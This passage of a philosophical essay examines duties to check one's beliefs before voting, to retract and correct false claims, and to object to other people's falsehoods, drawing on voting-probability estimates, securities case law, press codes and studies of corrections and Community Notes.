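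The $150 is the loss if her belief is false, so the value of a check is $150 multiplied by the chance that it would uncover a mistake. If she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that she has misread the table, looking at the headings is worth $3 to other people. At $20 an hour, the minute it takes costs her 33 cents. An hour of further reading would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 13 percent chance of correcting her. On this reasoning, she should start with the quick checks and stop when another hour is unlikely to change her vote.

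### When the argument collapses

The most disputed number is the chance that one vote will decide an election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated it from state forecasts a week before the 2008 American presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. They put the result at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. For uncompetitive states, 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting* (2020) suggests 1 in a billion.

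Mara's vote is decided by a simple national majority. For that case, Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* derives a minimum probability of a tie, assuming only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. On at least one side of the halfway mark, results then never become less likely as they get closer to a tie. With *n* other voters, that side contains *n*/2 possible results, whose total probability is at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as the average of these results, so its probability is at least 2*p*/*n*. If 150 million people vote and the sides are evenly matched, this minimum is 1 in 150 million.

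Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, gets a higher minimum by assuming that if the favourite fails to win, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten points. In American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, eleven of the twelve upsets were that close. His minimum is 10*p*/*n*, or 1 in 30 million for Mara.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from the false belief |
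|---|---|
| None | $150 |
| Chance of deciding is 1 in 30 million (Barnett's minimum, even race) | $50 |
| Chance is 1 in 60 million (average American voter, 2008) | $25 |
| Chance is 1 in 150 million (Ord's minimum, even race) | $10 |
| Chance is 1 in 1 billion (safe state) | $1.50 |
| Worse outcome costs $10 per person | $15 |
| Country has 30 million people, and the chance rises to 1 in 1 million | $150 |
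| Belief raises the chance of a bad vote by 50 points | $1,500 |
| Belief makes no difference to her vote | $0 |

The size of the country hardly matters, because in a larger population each vote is less likely to decide the election but the result affects more people. The closeness of the election matters far more. Suppose the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If it centres on an even split among 150 million voters, Mara's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 10 million. If it centres on 55 to 45, her expected loss falls to about $27, and at 60 to 40 it falls to about 16 cents. With a 2 percent chance of a misreading, those 16 cents shrink to about a third of a cent, which is less than the time spent glancing at the headings is worth. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) gives the real example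 of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote but the chance of a tied presidential vote is far less than 1 in 20 million.

Brennan once put the chance of casting the deciding vote far lower, at around 1 in 10 followed by 2,658 zeros for an election the size of the 2004 presidential race. He treated each voter as a separate coin toss with a 50.5 percent chance of landing on one side. With over 120 million tosses, the result is almost certain to fall within a tenth of a point of 50.5 percent, and no real forecast is that accurate. Barnett shows that the result depends heavily on the 50.5 percent assumption, since changing it to exactly 50 raises the expected benefit of a vote in Brennan's example from practically nothing to over a million dollars. Ord adds a real case from Victoria, Australia, where about 2.5 million people voted in 1985. One more vote for either party in a single province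 would have given that party control of the state's upper house.

The stakes are easier to exaggerate than the probability. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA* (2020) complains that people who defend voting in this way often make up how much better one candidate is than the other. The $100 in Mara's example is also made up. If lower limits saved some lives but added so much travel time that the two outcomes were about equally good, her mistake would do no expected harm.

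Some people will reject the method because they think nobody should act on a 1 in 10 million chance. Barnett answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose there are many nuclear reactors, each with many parts that have a one-in-a-million chance of failing disastrously on any given day. If engineers ignored all of those risks, there would soon be a catastrophe. The example is a strong argument against ignoring small chances altogether, though it is less help in deciding how much to give up for one. Mara would have to give up one minute.

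### Learning more or staying at home

Suppose Mara accepts that she should not vote on a careless belief. She could study the subject properly, but the philosopher Chris Freiman, quoted on Econlib, points out that voting well takes years of preparation, even though filling in a ballot takes only an hour. He compares it to an American college entrance exam, which takes a few hours to sit but years to prepare for. In Bet On It's *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, he argues that most people should spend their political time on private altruism that does more good instead.

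The calculation partly supports Freiman's argument. If Mara abstained, a tie might be settled by a coin toss, so casting a well-informed vote instead of abstaining does only half as much good as casting one instead of a bad vote. In the original example, that half is worth $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 value of a hundred hours of study at $20 an hour but far more than the $100 value of five hours. But his argument is a reason to abstain and does not excuse careless voting.

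Brennan thinks that people who would vote badly ought to abstain. Nobody has to become a surgeon, but anyone who does should be competent, and he thinks the same is true of voters. Because he accepts that one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, he cannot base this duty on the harm one bad vote does. On his figures, a voter puts her neighbours at more risk by driving to the polling station than by voting irrationally. He relies instead on a duty not to take part in collectively harmful activities when "the personal cost of restraint is low" (*Polluting the Polls*). If Ord and Barnett are right about close elections, he could argue more simply that a bad vote is worth avoiding because of the same larger probability that makes a good vote worth casting.

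Michael Huemer also recommends abstaining, but because voters are ignorant. In a passage that the blog post *don't vote* (2014) reproduces, he argues that in most elections voters could not identify the better candidate no matter how hard they studied. He says it is unreasonable to demand great effort for a one-in-ten-million chance of "a modest benefit for society". He concludes that nobody has to vote and that the ill-informed are obliged not to.

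Ignorance alone doesn't justify that last step. If Mara has a probability *q* of choosing the better side, her vote is worth (2*q* − 1) × $1,500 compared with staying at home. At 55 percent it does $150 of expected good, and at 45 percent it does $150 of expected harm. If she knows nothing and guesses, her chance is 50 percent, so she wastes her time but does no expected harm. The case for abstaining is therefore strongest when voters are wrong more often than a coin flip would be. Brennan needs something like Caplan's claim that voters make systematic errors, and he assumes it for the sake of argument.

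Mara is in that position, since her misreading makes her more likely to choose the worse side. But Brennan himself raises the objection that people who ought to abstain are unlikely to realize it. Advice to stay at home may also mostly persuade scrupulous people, who may be better voters than those who ignore it. Still, while Mara mostly can't follow a rule against voting when biased, she can follow one against voting on a table she hasn't read, because she knows whether she has read the headings.

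Abstaining and voting well are more compatible than they seem. Barnett notes that voting can be rational given the beliefs a person ought to have, even if voting on her actual beliefs would be a mistake.

### Leaving it to the experts

Mara could also find out what road-safety researchers think and vote accordingly, which takes far less time than studying the subject herself. If the researchers agree and have a 90 percent chance of being right, her vote is worth $1,200.

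The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Brennan discusses, proposes a division of labour in which citizens, like a ship's passengers, choose the destination, and experts, like the captain, know how to get there. On speed limits, Mara would decide how much travel time a life is worth and leave it to researchers to estimate how many lives a lower limit saves. But a yes-or-no vote depends on both answers, so she still has to combine them herself.

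Huemer, in *In Praise of Passivity*, wants voters to defer in a more one-sided way. His rule of thumb is that people should not force restrictions on others unless experts, debating freely, find the value of those restrictions essentially uncontroversial. He compares this to the medical maxim "first, do no harm." Mara would have to oppose lower speed limits if researchers disagreed about them. But keeping a high limit also imposes a risk on pedestrians, who cannot opt out of the traffic. The rule protects drivers from being restricted by mistake, but leaves pedestrians to bear the risk if the limit is too high.

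Deferring also affects what a person should read or watch. Millar, in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity*, argues that where scientists clearly agree, laypeople, unlike experts, have an epistemic obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to material that denies the consensus. He thinks a layperson should change the channel if a television pundit announces that COVID-19 is no worse than flu.

His argument depends on psychology. People tend to accept claims they don't know enough to test, and they accept them more readily each time they hear them. In one experiment he cites, people who had read a statement three times in two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70 percent of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the source was unreliable. Even a claim that people reject can do harm. In another experiment, reading that 97 percent of climate scientists agree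 about human-caused warming made people's estimates of that agreement more accurate, but then reading that there was no consensus erased the gain. People can't rely on later corrections either, since many had no detectable effect after three days.

A climate scientist can spot the errors in a sceptical article and may learn something from the rest, but a layperson will probably miss some of the errors and could have learned most of the truths from a better source. Millar argues that the layperson is therefore obliged to avoid such articles, whether one judges her reading by its results, by whether it respects truth, or by what an intellectually humble person would do.

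Millar's rule depends on what scientists think, not on what the reader already believes, so it isn't advice to hide from criticism, even if it sounds like it. A man who doubts climate change would have to give up his favourite websites. The rule doesn't require him to believe whatever scientists say, and he remains free to study the evidence behind the consensus.

The rule works only where a layperson can tell that there is a consensus. Millar suggests checking surveys of scientists, review articles and reports from national academies, which is enough for vaccines or evolution. These sources will not settle whether a politician took bribes, because no profession studies that politician. If the consensus is wrong, laypeople who follow the rule must wait for the experts to notice. The obligation is also epistemic, and becomes moral only with a further premise about other people, such as that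 a misinformed vote can harm them.

### Does doing one's own research help?

The calculation so far assumes that checking makes people more accurate. Reading the headings on an official table almost certainly does. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of check, typing a claim into a search engine, in five experiments with Americans.

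In the first experiment, 3,006 people each judged three popular news articles within two days of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of them to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and an article counted as false or misleading if that was their most common verdict. The later experiments varied this design. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often people rated an article as true.

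| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not statistically significant) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, with articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 5. As in 1, with software recording the searches | +10.7 | +15 |

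In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had believed it changed to false. If a search gave Mara that 5.8 percent chance of dropping her false belief, the search would be worth about $9 to other people, compared with almost $150 for the headings.

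The fifth experiment suggests why. Some people pasted the article's headline or web address into the search engine, and 77 percent of those searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable source 63 percent of the time, and searches for "famine" without it never did. Searchers who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable news sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who did not search, but searchers who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to. The researchers did not assign the search results at random, so the kind of person who searches badly may explain part of that difference.

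The results are better for someone who reads mostly true news, because searching also increased belief in true articles. If wrongly judging an article true is as bad as rightly judging one true is good, the fifth experiment implies that searching helps when more than about 42 percent of the articles are true, while the second implies a threshold of about 77 percent.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect on false claims. After 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, which may have helped them search well. The study is much smaller than the five experiments, but it is evidence against a general rule that searching backfires.

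So a duty of inquiry should not be a duty to "look it up". If Mara searched for "lower speed limits kill", she would probably find other people who had made the same mistake. She would do better to search in neutral words, and better still to open the original table.

### Individual effort and the information environment

If careful people still pick up false beliefs, perhaps the fault lies with the sources around them. Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, concludes that social media users have no reasonable way to protect their beliefs from most of the harm misinformation does. Stopping to think helps only when a claim conflicts with something the user already knows, and few people know much about vaccine trials or election security. One study found that people who were indifferent to truth, or rigid in their opinions, were much more likely to believe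 myths about COVID-19. But the myths were crude, such as the claim that pepper in food prevents infection, and it is unclear how anyone would train a person to be less rigid. Millar thinks such efforts bring marginal gains at best and that reformers should change the platforms instead.

That may be right about education policy, but the expected-harm argument is about marginal gains, and a check that removes one false belief in fifty can still be worth the effort. Mara also made her mistake because she didn't read an accurate table that was in front of her. Misinformation didn't cause it, and no change to a social media platform would have made her read the table.

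The structural view still gives individuals something to do. Millar (2024), in *Epistemic obligations and free speech*, argues that when people each have an obligation that is too hard to meet alone but easy to meet together, they share an obligation to act together. He imagines a child who has lost a treasured object in an enormous field. Nobody could fairly expect one passer-by to search it for hours, but if dozens of people are there and each could search a small patch, each ought to join in. Similarly, he thinks few people can give up search engines and social media, but citizens of a democracy can sign petitions, write to their representatives and vote for laws that limit the spread of misinformation.

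The principle is plausible for the field, where everyone can see what the child has lost. It is harder to apply to laws about misinformation, because someone has to decide what counts as false. Millar suggests relying on widespread agreement among independent fact-checkers, as researchers do. But a mistake written into law could do more harm than one that spoils a study, because it could keep a true claim from the people who need it. Citizens would also have to judge whether a proposed law was good, so the shared obligation still leaves each of them with a duty to inquire.

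Some improvements can be made without a law. The statistics office misled Mara partly by putting the later year on the left, where most readers expect the earlier one. Once she discovers her mistake, she could write to ask the office to swap the columns. The letter would take ten minutes and might stop thousands of other voters from misreading the table the same way.

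## The duty to take back a false claim

A letter to the statistics office would help future readers, but not Mara's forty colleagues, who still believe her claim that lower limits kill people. Suppose she discovers her mistake on Tuesday and the vote is on Thursday.

If a driver's load of timber slides onto a dark road, any motorist who sees it has some reason to stop and clear it away. The driver has a much stronger reason, because the danger came from his truck. This is true whether he tied the load badly or a faulty strap snapped. Even if the strap was faulty and he did nothing wrong by setting out, it would be wrong for him to drive on without clearing the road.

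Mara's false claim is a similar danger, since some of her colleagues may rely on it when they vote. She spread it, so she has a stronger reason than a bystander to correct it. She is also better placed to do so, because she knows whom she told and can explain exactly what went wrong. A stranger who wrote to the forty people she told would first have to convince them that Mara had misread the table.

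This argument applies even if Mara read the table carefully and the table was misprinted. The statistics office made the mistake and owes its readers a correction, but it doesn't know that Mara passed the figures on to forty people, and she could email them in a few minutes. Fault would matter more if correcting the mistake were difficult. If one of the forty had moved abroad and left no address, Mara might be obliged to put some effort into finding him if she had been careless, but much less if she had been careful.

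Someone who tells her colleagues something false seems to have a perfect duty to take it back. A perfect duty is owed to particular people, in this case the colleagues who heard the claim from her. Correcting forty strangers on a forum would not fulfil it, though she may have duties to strangers too. She can't trace everyone who heard the claim second-hand, so she can only ask her colleagues to pass the correction on to them.

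If the false claim is an accusation, the speaker owes a duty to the accused as well as to his listeners. Someone who learns that the plagiarism rumour he passed on is false should tell everyone who heard it from him. If they have been avoiding the author for a month, the author can fairly expect an explanation too.

### Retraction as a rule of speech

Some philosophers think a duty to retract is part of what it is to assert something. *The truth about assertion and retraction*, by Kneer and Marsili, reviews experiments on a rule proposed by the philosopher John MacFarlane. Under this rule, a speaker who claimed *p* in one context, c1, and has not withdrawn it must retract it in a later context, c2, if *p* "is not true as used at c1 and assessed from c2." If a colleague shows Mara from the table's headings that her claim is false, she has to take it back, however carefully she read the table,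 because the rule depends only on whether the claim is true.

MacFarlane refers to two contexts because he thinks the truth of some claims depends on who is judging them and when. As a child, he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He has since changed his mind, and he says he would retract the remark if someone reminded him of it.

Kneer tested a similar case. John loves fish sticks when he is five and calls them delicious, but twenty years later he no longer likes them. His sister Sally says he is required to take back what he said. Participants disagreed with her, and they also disagreed when she said his childhood claim was false.

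An earlier experiment by Knobe and Yalcin seemed to support MacFarlane's rule. In their story, Sally says that Joe *might* be in Boston, and then George gets an email from Joe saying that he is in Berkeley. Participants did not think Sally had said anything false, but they thought it would be appropriate for her to take back her claim. Kneer repeated the experiment but asked whether she was *required* to take it back, and participants did not think she was. Marques's *Falsity and Retraction* reports further experiments on "might" that also count against MacFarlane's view.

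Kneer and Marsili conclude that speakers are not required to retract false claims, but cases about taste and possibility cannot support such a broad conclusion. John was right about what he liked when he was five, and Sally was right that Joe might be in Boston, given what she knew. Mara said that deaths had risen when they had fallen, so her claim was false when she made it, and the other two cases don't show whether she must retract it.

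Another experiment in their review is closer to her case. In it, someone calls a basketball player lousy, and the player later wins an award. Participants were more inclined to think the speaker should retract the remark if he had made it in public rather than in private. Kneer and Marsili suggest that participants may have been thinking of a moral rule against disparaging good players in public. If so, people connect retraction with the harm a claim does as well as with its truth.

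Researchers also disagree about whether a careful speaker breaks a rule by saying something false. Kneer and Marsili interpret the evidence as showing that most people find such a statement permissible. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* replies that this result came from a flaw in the earlier studies, and that follow-up studies without the flaw found the opposite. Mara's duty does not depend on who is right, just as the driver has to clear the road even if he tied his load properly.

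Mara should take back her false claim even if no one challenges it. The colleagues who trust her most are the least likely to object, and they most need to hear that she was wrong.

### Making amends

Mara could retract her claim by sending her colleagues one line saying that she had the speed-limit figures the wrong way round, but they might still wonder whether to believe the next thing she tells them. In *Epistemic Atonement*, Woodard uses the title phrase for making up for failures such as believing badly, and argues that this requires restoring trust and indicating trustworthiness. Her examples include politicians who change their minds about whether vaccines cause autism. They often face criticism, especially from people who agree with the change, even though their new view may be better than their old one.

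The criticism may arise partly because a change of mind does not show how a politician will form his next opinion. He might have followed the evidence or the polls. If he explains which studies he had ignored and why he now accepts them, voters have some basis for judging how he forms opinions. Mara can do the same for her colleagues by admitting that she skipped the headings and attaching the table so that they can check it.

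Mara has a failure to make up for only if she was careless. If a misprint misled her, a plain retraction that mentions the misprint is enough. Even if she was careless, she cannot have a duty to succeed in regaining her colleagues' trust, because that is their decision. She can only give them good reasons to trust her again. *Forgiveness and the Repairing of Epistemic Trust* argues that people who make mistakes can share knowledge only if they can repair trust through forgiveness. If so, her colleagues also have a role in repairing trust. If they ignored her permanently after one admitted mistake, they would also miss whatever she gets right.

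### Correcting and updating

American securities law specifies more exactly when a speaker must revisit an earlier statement. In 1988 Cummins began producing diesel engines redesigned to meet new emissions standards. A shareholder, Alan Stransky, alleged that warranty payments in early 1989 were more than 50 percent higher than in the same months of previous years, and that the directors kept this quiet to prop up the share price and put off a hostile takeover. That April, the company announced that the engines "were coming down on their cost curves."

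Judge Kanne (1995), in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc*, distinguished two duties that people often confuse. A duty to correct applies when a company makes a statement about the past or present that it believes is true and later discovers was false at the time. The company must then correct the statement "within a reasonable time". A duty to update would apply when later events prove a forecast wrong. The court declined to recognize that duty, partly because courts applying the rule against fraud judge a statement by the circumstances in which it was made. But it let Stransky argue that Cummins should have corrected its statement about costs, which might have included warranty costs.

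In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judge Easterbrook (2001) illustrated the difference. A company that reports earning $500 million last year when it earned $400 million must fix the error. A company that predicts a quarterly profit of $125 million and makes $100 million has nothing to correct. Abbott's shareholders had complained that its annual report did not mention a threatening letter from a regulator, but the company had filed the report eight days before the date on the letter.

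By this test, Mara must correct her claim that deaths rose. Suppose instead she had correctly said that deaths fell last year, and they then rose this year. Kanne thinks there could not logically be a duty to update a statement like that, since it is still true of last year. If Mara had predicted that deaths would fall, only a duty to update could require her to revisit the prediction.

Some courts have been more willing to accept such a duty. In *Good v. Zenith Electronics Corp* (1990), the Northern District of Illinois quoted an earlier ruling that a company must update a correct public statement if later events make it materially misleading. The law firm Venable notes in *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information* that courts have sometimes found this duty even though federal securities law has no specific provision for it. In April 2024, the Supreme Court held that companies are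 not liable under one part of Rule 10b-5, the securities fraud rule, for a pure omission, meaning a silence that does not make any of their statements misleading, as the law firm Katten explains in *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*.

Easterbrook separated the two duties mainly to preserve a system in which companies report periodically rather than continuously. That reason doesn't apply in ordinary life. Suppose Mara correctly tells a colleague that the ice on a lake is safe for skating, and a thaw sets in before he goes. She said nothing false, but she would be wrong not to warn him. A moral duty to update is plausible when a speaker learns that things have changed and knows that someone is still relying on what she said, but it can't require her to keep checking everything she has said.

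Companies also have a stricter legal duty while they are still using a statement. A prospectus for new shares has to be accurate both when the company files it and when the company uses it to sell the shares. Similarly, Mara the podcaster recorded her episode a month ago, but she should not leave it online unchanged, because new listeners will assume she still stands by the claim.

### Prompt and prominent

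Kanne's opinion does not define a reasonable time or specify where a company must publish a correction or how it should word one. Press codes give more detail. The Editors' Code of Practice, which many British newspapers follow, requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and to publish an apology where appropriate. In the United States, under the voluntary code of the Society of Professional Journalists, journalists should correct mistakes promptly and prominently and explain their corrections clearly.

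For Mara, "promptly" means before Thursday's vote, when her colleagues will act on the claim. A correction on Friday would be too late to change the result, but it would still be worth sending because they may repeat what she told them.

How prominent a correction must be depends on how the audience heard the original claim. If Mara made the claim at a staff meeting that all forty employees attended, a note in a shared folder that few of them open is not enough. If she made it on her podcast, she should correct it in the next episode as well as in the old episode's written notes, because many listeners never read the notes.

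A retraction should make clear what was false. If Mara says only that "some people have raised questions about the speed-limit figures," she hasn't corrected the error. She should say that she mixed up the years and that deaths fell from 400 to 340.

A correction also has to reach people who find the original later. Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, describe a 2013 study reporting that Germans with noble-sounding surnames were more likely to work as managers. Its authors corrected the finding in 2014, but in January 2018 a major German weekly cited the original uncritically. Once someone alerted the journalist, she published a correction within a month of her article. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that journals and databases should always link a correction closely to the original.

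### Researchers who keep their doubts to themselves

Rohrer and colleagues ran the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to describe findings they had published but no longer trusted because of their own mistakes. In one of the thirteen statements the project received, Christopher Chabris withdrew his support for a 1992 finding that the right half of the brain matters more for chess masters' skill at recognizing positions. He and his co-author had analysed the data in many ways and reported the most favourable result. He added that the claim might still be true.

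His statement is a good model for someone who has lost her evidence without learning that her claim was false. If Mara discovered only that her source often mislabels its tables, she should tell her colleagues that she can no longer vouch for the figures, rather than announce that lower limits save lives.

Chabris's case also shows why the person who made a claim is often the best one to withdraw it. Readers of the chess paper could not see which other analyses he had tried, so they might have had to repeat the experiment to discover the problem. That would have been hard. Chabris once tried to repeat a related experiment and could not recruit enough chess masters.

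The project also surveyed a non-representative sample of 316 scientists, of whom 139 (44 percent) had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings. These 139 then answered questions about the case for which they felt most responsible. The loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17 percent of these cases, and only three cases involved a retraction or formal correction.

Among those who had not gone public, 68 percent said they were not sure enough of their doubts. This is a weak reason for silence, because a researcher can publish a doubt as a doubt. Another 46 percent thought disclosure unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention. That is a better reason, since a claim that nobody relies on does little harm, but an author may not know who is relying on it. A third did not want to hurt their co-authors' feelings, and 24 percent worried about how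 others would see the admission. (Respondents could give more than one reason.)

Correcting a paper can be quick. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women's preference for attractive make-up rises and falls with their testosterone levels. After a colleague raised concerns about their statistical model, they looked into it over a couple of days, found that the key result no longer held, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper.

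### What people do after a public correction

Scientists who lose confidence in a finding can often keep their doubts private. On the social media platform X, other users can publicly correct a post through a system called Community Notes. X displays a note only if contributors who have disagreed in the past rate it helpful.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed 237,677 posts between October 2022 and June 2024. Each post had a fact-checking note written for it, but not all the notes were displayed. Users deleted their posts in 17.3 percent of cases where the note was displayed and 9.8 percent where it was not. Some of this gap could exist because the posts with displayed notes were worse.

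*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2025) reduced this problem by comparing posts whose notes scored just above the cut-off for display with posts whose notes scored just below it, since such posts should otherwise be similar. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, the researchers analysed 264,600 posts from 2024 and 2025 and found that users were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its note was public. The researchers think these users mainly want to protect their reputations. Users with verified accounts were particularly quick to delete.

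Deleting a post only partly fulfills the duty. It stops new people from seeing the claim, but people who have already seen it do not learn that it was false. It also removes the note attached to the post, so a reader who comes back to check finds nothing. Deletion also often happens late. In the 2024 data, posts with displayed notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half the reposts they would get in 36 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. To repair the damage, an author would publish a new post saying what was wrong with the old one.

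If a public correction led people to make amends in Woodard's sense, their later posts should be more reliable. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, or over a similar period for comparison accounts whose notes stayed hidden. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by an estimated −0.1 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to +2.6 percent). There was also no significant overall change in the number of misleading posts.

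The quarter of accounts that a language model had rated most misleading beforehand posted 10.2 percent more after a correction. Weaker evidence suggests they also produced 8.3 percent more misleading posts. Perhaps they took the note as an attack, although the data do not show their reasons. *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that authors posted less after receiving a note, but it also found no significant change in the quality of their posts. So a public note can get a claim withdrawn without making its author more careful.

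### Does lost trust weaken the duty?

Mara may fear that her colleagues will trust her less if she admits her mistake. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether news organizations lose trust when they admit theirs. The 2,862 American participants first saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then saw a second feed that contained a retraction by the CBC, a critic's post questioning the story, both or neither, depending on their group.

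The table shows the effects on two four-point scales, compared with the group that saw neither message.

| Second feed | Accuracy of belief about the story | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's post | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, critic first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Without any correction, 63.3 percent of participants thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. The figure was 19.0 percent after the CBC's retraction and 53.2 percent after the critic's post. This difference does not show that people always listen more to the original source, because the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only raised doubts.

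The loss of trust was small, but it gives newsrooms a reason to keep quiet. Even when a critic had already questioned the story, the CBC lost more trust if it also retracted than if it said nothing. An organization that cared only about its reputation might therefore never correct itself, which is why it needs a duty to do so. But participants who saw only the critic's post were not told that the CBC knew about its error, and they might have trusted it much less if they had learned of a cover-up. The experiment also used only one story and one outlet, both unfamiliar to participants, and did not measure long-term trust.

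The researchers' partners argue in a Nieman Lab article about the study that journalists should accept a short-term loss of credibility. Their argument is strong when the trust was undeserved. If Mara's colleagues learn that she skipped the headings and become more cautious about her statistics, they are judging her more accurately. Hiding the mistake to keep their confidence would mislead them a second time.

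Taking back the claim can also help other people much more than it burdens Mara. On the invented figures used earlier for a close vote, each person with her false belief causes an expected loss of $150. If ten of her colleagues believe her, the total is $1,500. An email that worked as well as the CBC's retraction would remove about 70 percent of that, or $1,050.

Mara's colleagues could still lose too much trust in her. They know about her mistake because she told them, but they don't know how many mistakes other people have kept quiet about. Rohrer and colleagues point out that willingness to admit errors is not a reliable sign of making more of them, and may show that a person cares about getting things right. If people trust Mara less than someone who never admits an error, they reward others for hiding theirs.

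The objection that admitting errors reduces trust is more serious when other people's safety depends on that trust. Suppose a flood-warning service is about to order an evacuation when it discovers a small error in last year's rainfall figures. If it announced the error first, some people might ignore the order and drown. The service may delay the correction until everyone is safe, unless the error affects which streets will flood, because people would then need the correction to decide where to go.

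## The duty to correct other people's false beliefs

Suppose Mara makes a claim at a staff meeting based on a misreading of a table, and her colleague Theo, who read it correctly, stays silent. Theo did not cause her mistake, but he still had some reason to correct it, just as a motorist has some reason to stop when he finds timber that another driver dropped on a dark road. Lackey thinks the duty to object in such cases is epistemic as well as moral.

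One moral reason to correct other people's false beliefs is that those beliefs can cause serious harm. A false charge of plagiarism can end a career, and a mistaken eyewitness can send an innocent man to prison. If one sentence would prevent such a harm, keeping quiet is hard to defend.

The epistemic side conflicts with what Lackey calls the standard view. On that view, epistemic duties concern only beliefs, and only one's own, so Theo did everything he had to do when he read the headings. Lackey rejects both claims, since objecting is an action that aims to improve someone else's beliefs. She thinks that if I could save a starving person by handing him an apple from my kitchen table, I have a moral duty to do it. Similarly, she thinks I have an epistemic duty to prevent a bad belief if a minor correction would be enough. If truth is valuable, she sees no reason why people should have to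 promote it only in themselves.

That last step needs more argument. I am more responsible for looking after my own health than yours, even though yours is worth as much. Still, Lackey claims only that people sometimes owe each other this help. On public matters, it also makes little difference whether the duty is purely epistemic. If Theo stays silent, his colleagues may vote on the basis of a false claim, which gives him a moral reason to speak.

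### How much objecting is enough?

Lackey points out that correcting every falsehood on billboards, in online comments, from strangers on aeroplanes and in her children's conversations with their friends would take up nearly every waking hour. Morality does not require people to give almost all their income to the poor, and she thinks the duty to object to falsehoods is limited in a similar way.

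The duty also depends on what other people do. If a guest says that a restaurant closes at eleven, and another guest replies that she was there last night and it stays open until midnight, nobody else needs to say anything. A second correction might even be unkind if the first guest is already embarrassed. If everyone else stays silent, the duty becomes more pressing. Promises do not work like this. If Bill visits Rose in hospital, anyone else who promised to visit her is still obliged to go.

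The duty also varies with social status, which for Lackey includes race, sex and class as well as authority and expertise. Fame would count too. If a tenured white male professor hears a sexist remark, he may have a greater duty to object than a junior colleague who is a black woman, because people are more likely to listen to him and he has less to lose. A paediatrician likewise has a greater duty than most people to defend the safety of vaccines.

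Lackey adds that a person can make only so many effective objections. Colleagues soon stop listening to someone who complains about everything, and thirty-five objections from one person carry less weight than one each from thirty-five people. People therefore have to choose when to object, much as they choose where to give money, which is why she models the duty on charity. Theo could use this as an excuse and always say that he is saving his objections for something more important, but nobody should believe him if he never makes any.

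In some cases he has no such choice. Lackey imagines a cancer researcher at a conference who hears a colleague praise a treatment that the researcher has tried for three years and found ineffective and often harmful. She has to speak up about that treatment, and correcting a different error in a journal would not be a substitute. Theo's situation is similar if he is the only person at the meeting who has read the headings, since the vote is on Thursday and one sentence could prevent the mistake.

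### Does it matter who objects?

Lackey supports her point about status by citing a Twitter experiment from Munger (2016), *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*. Munger identified 242 white men who regularly posted offensive content and had directed a racist slur at another user. He left 51 alone and replied to each of the others from an account he controlled, with a reminder that such language hurts real people. The account appeared to belong to either a white or a black man, and had either ten followers at most or between 500 and 550, most of whom Munger had bought.

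Only replies from white accounts with many followers clearly reduced the use of the slur. In the first week, the men who received them cut their use by 0.26 slurs a day more than the men Munger left alone. The difference was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months it was no longer statistically significant. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times over that month. Among the 84 men who showed their name or photograph, no kind of reply helped, and those who heard from a black account with few followers used the slur more.

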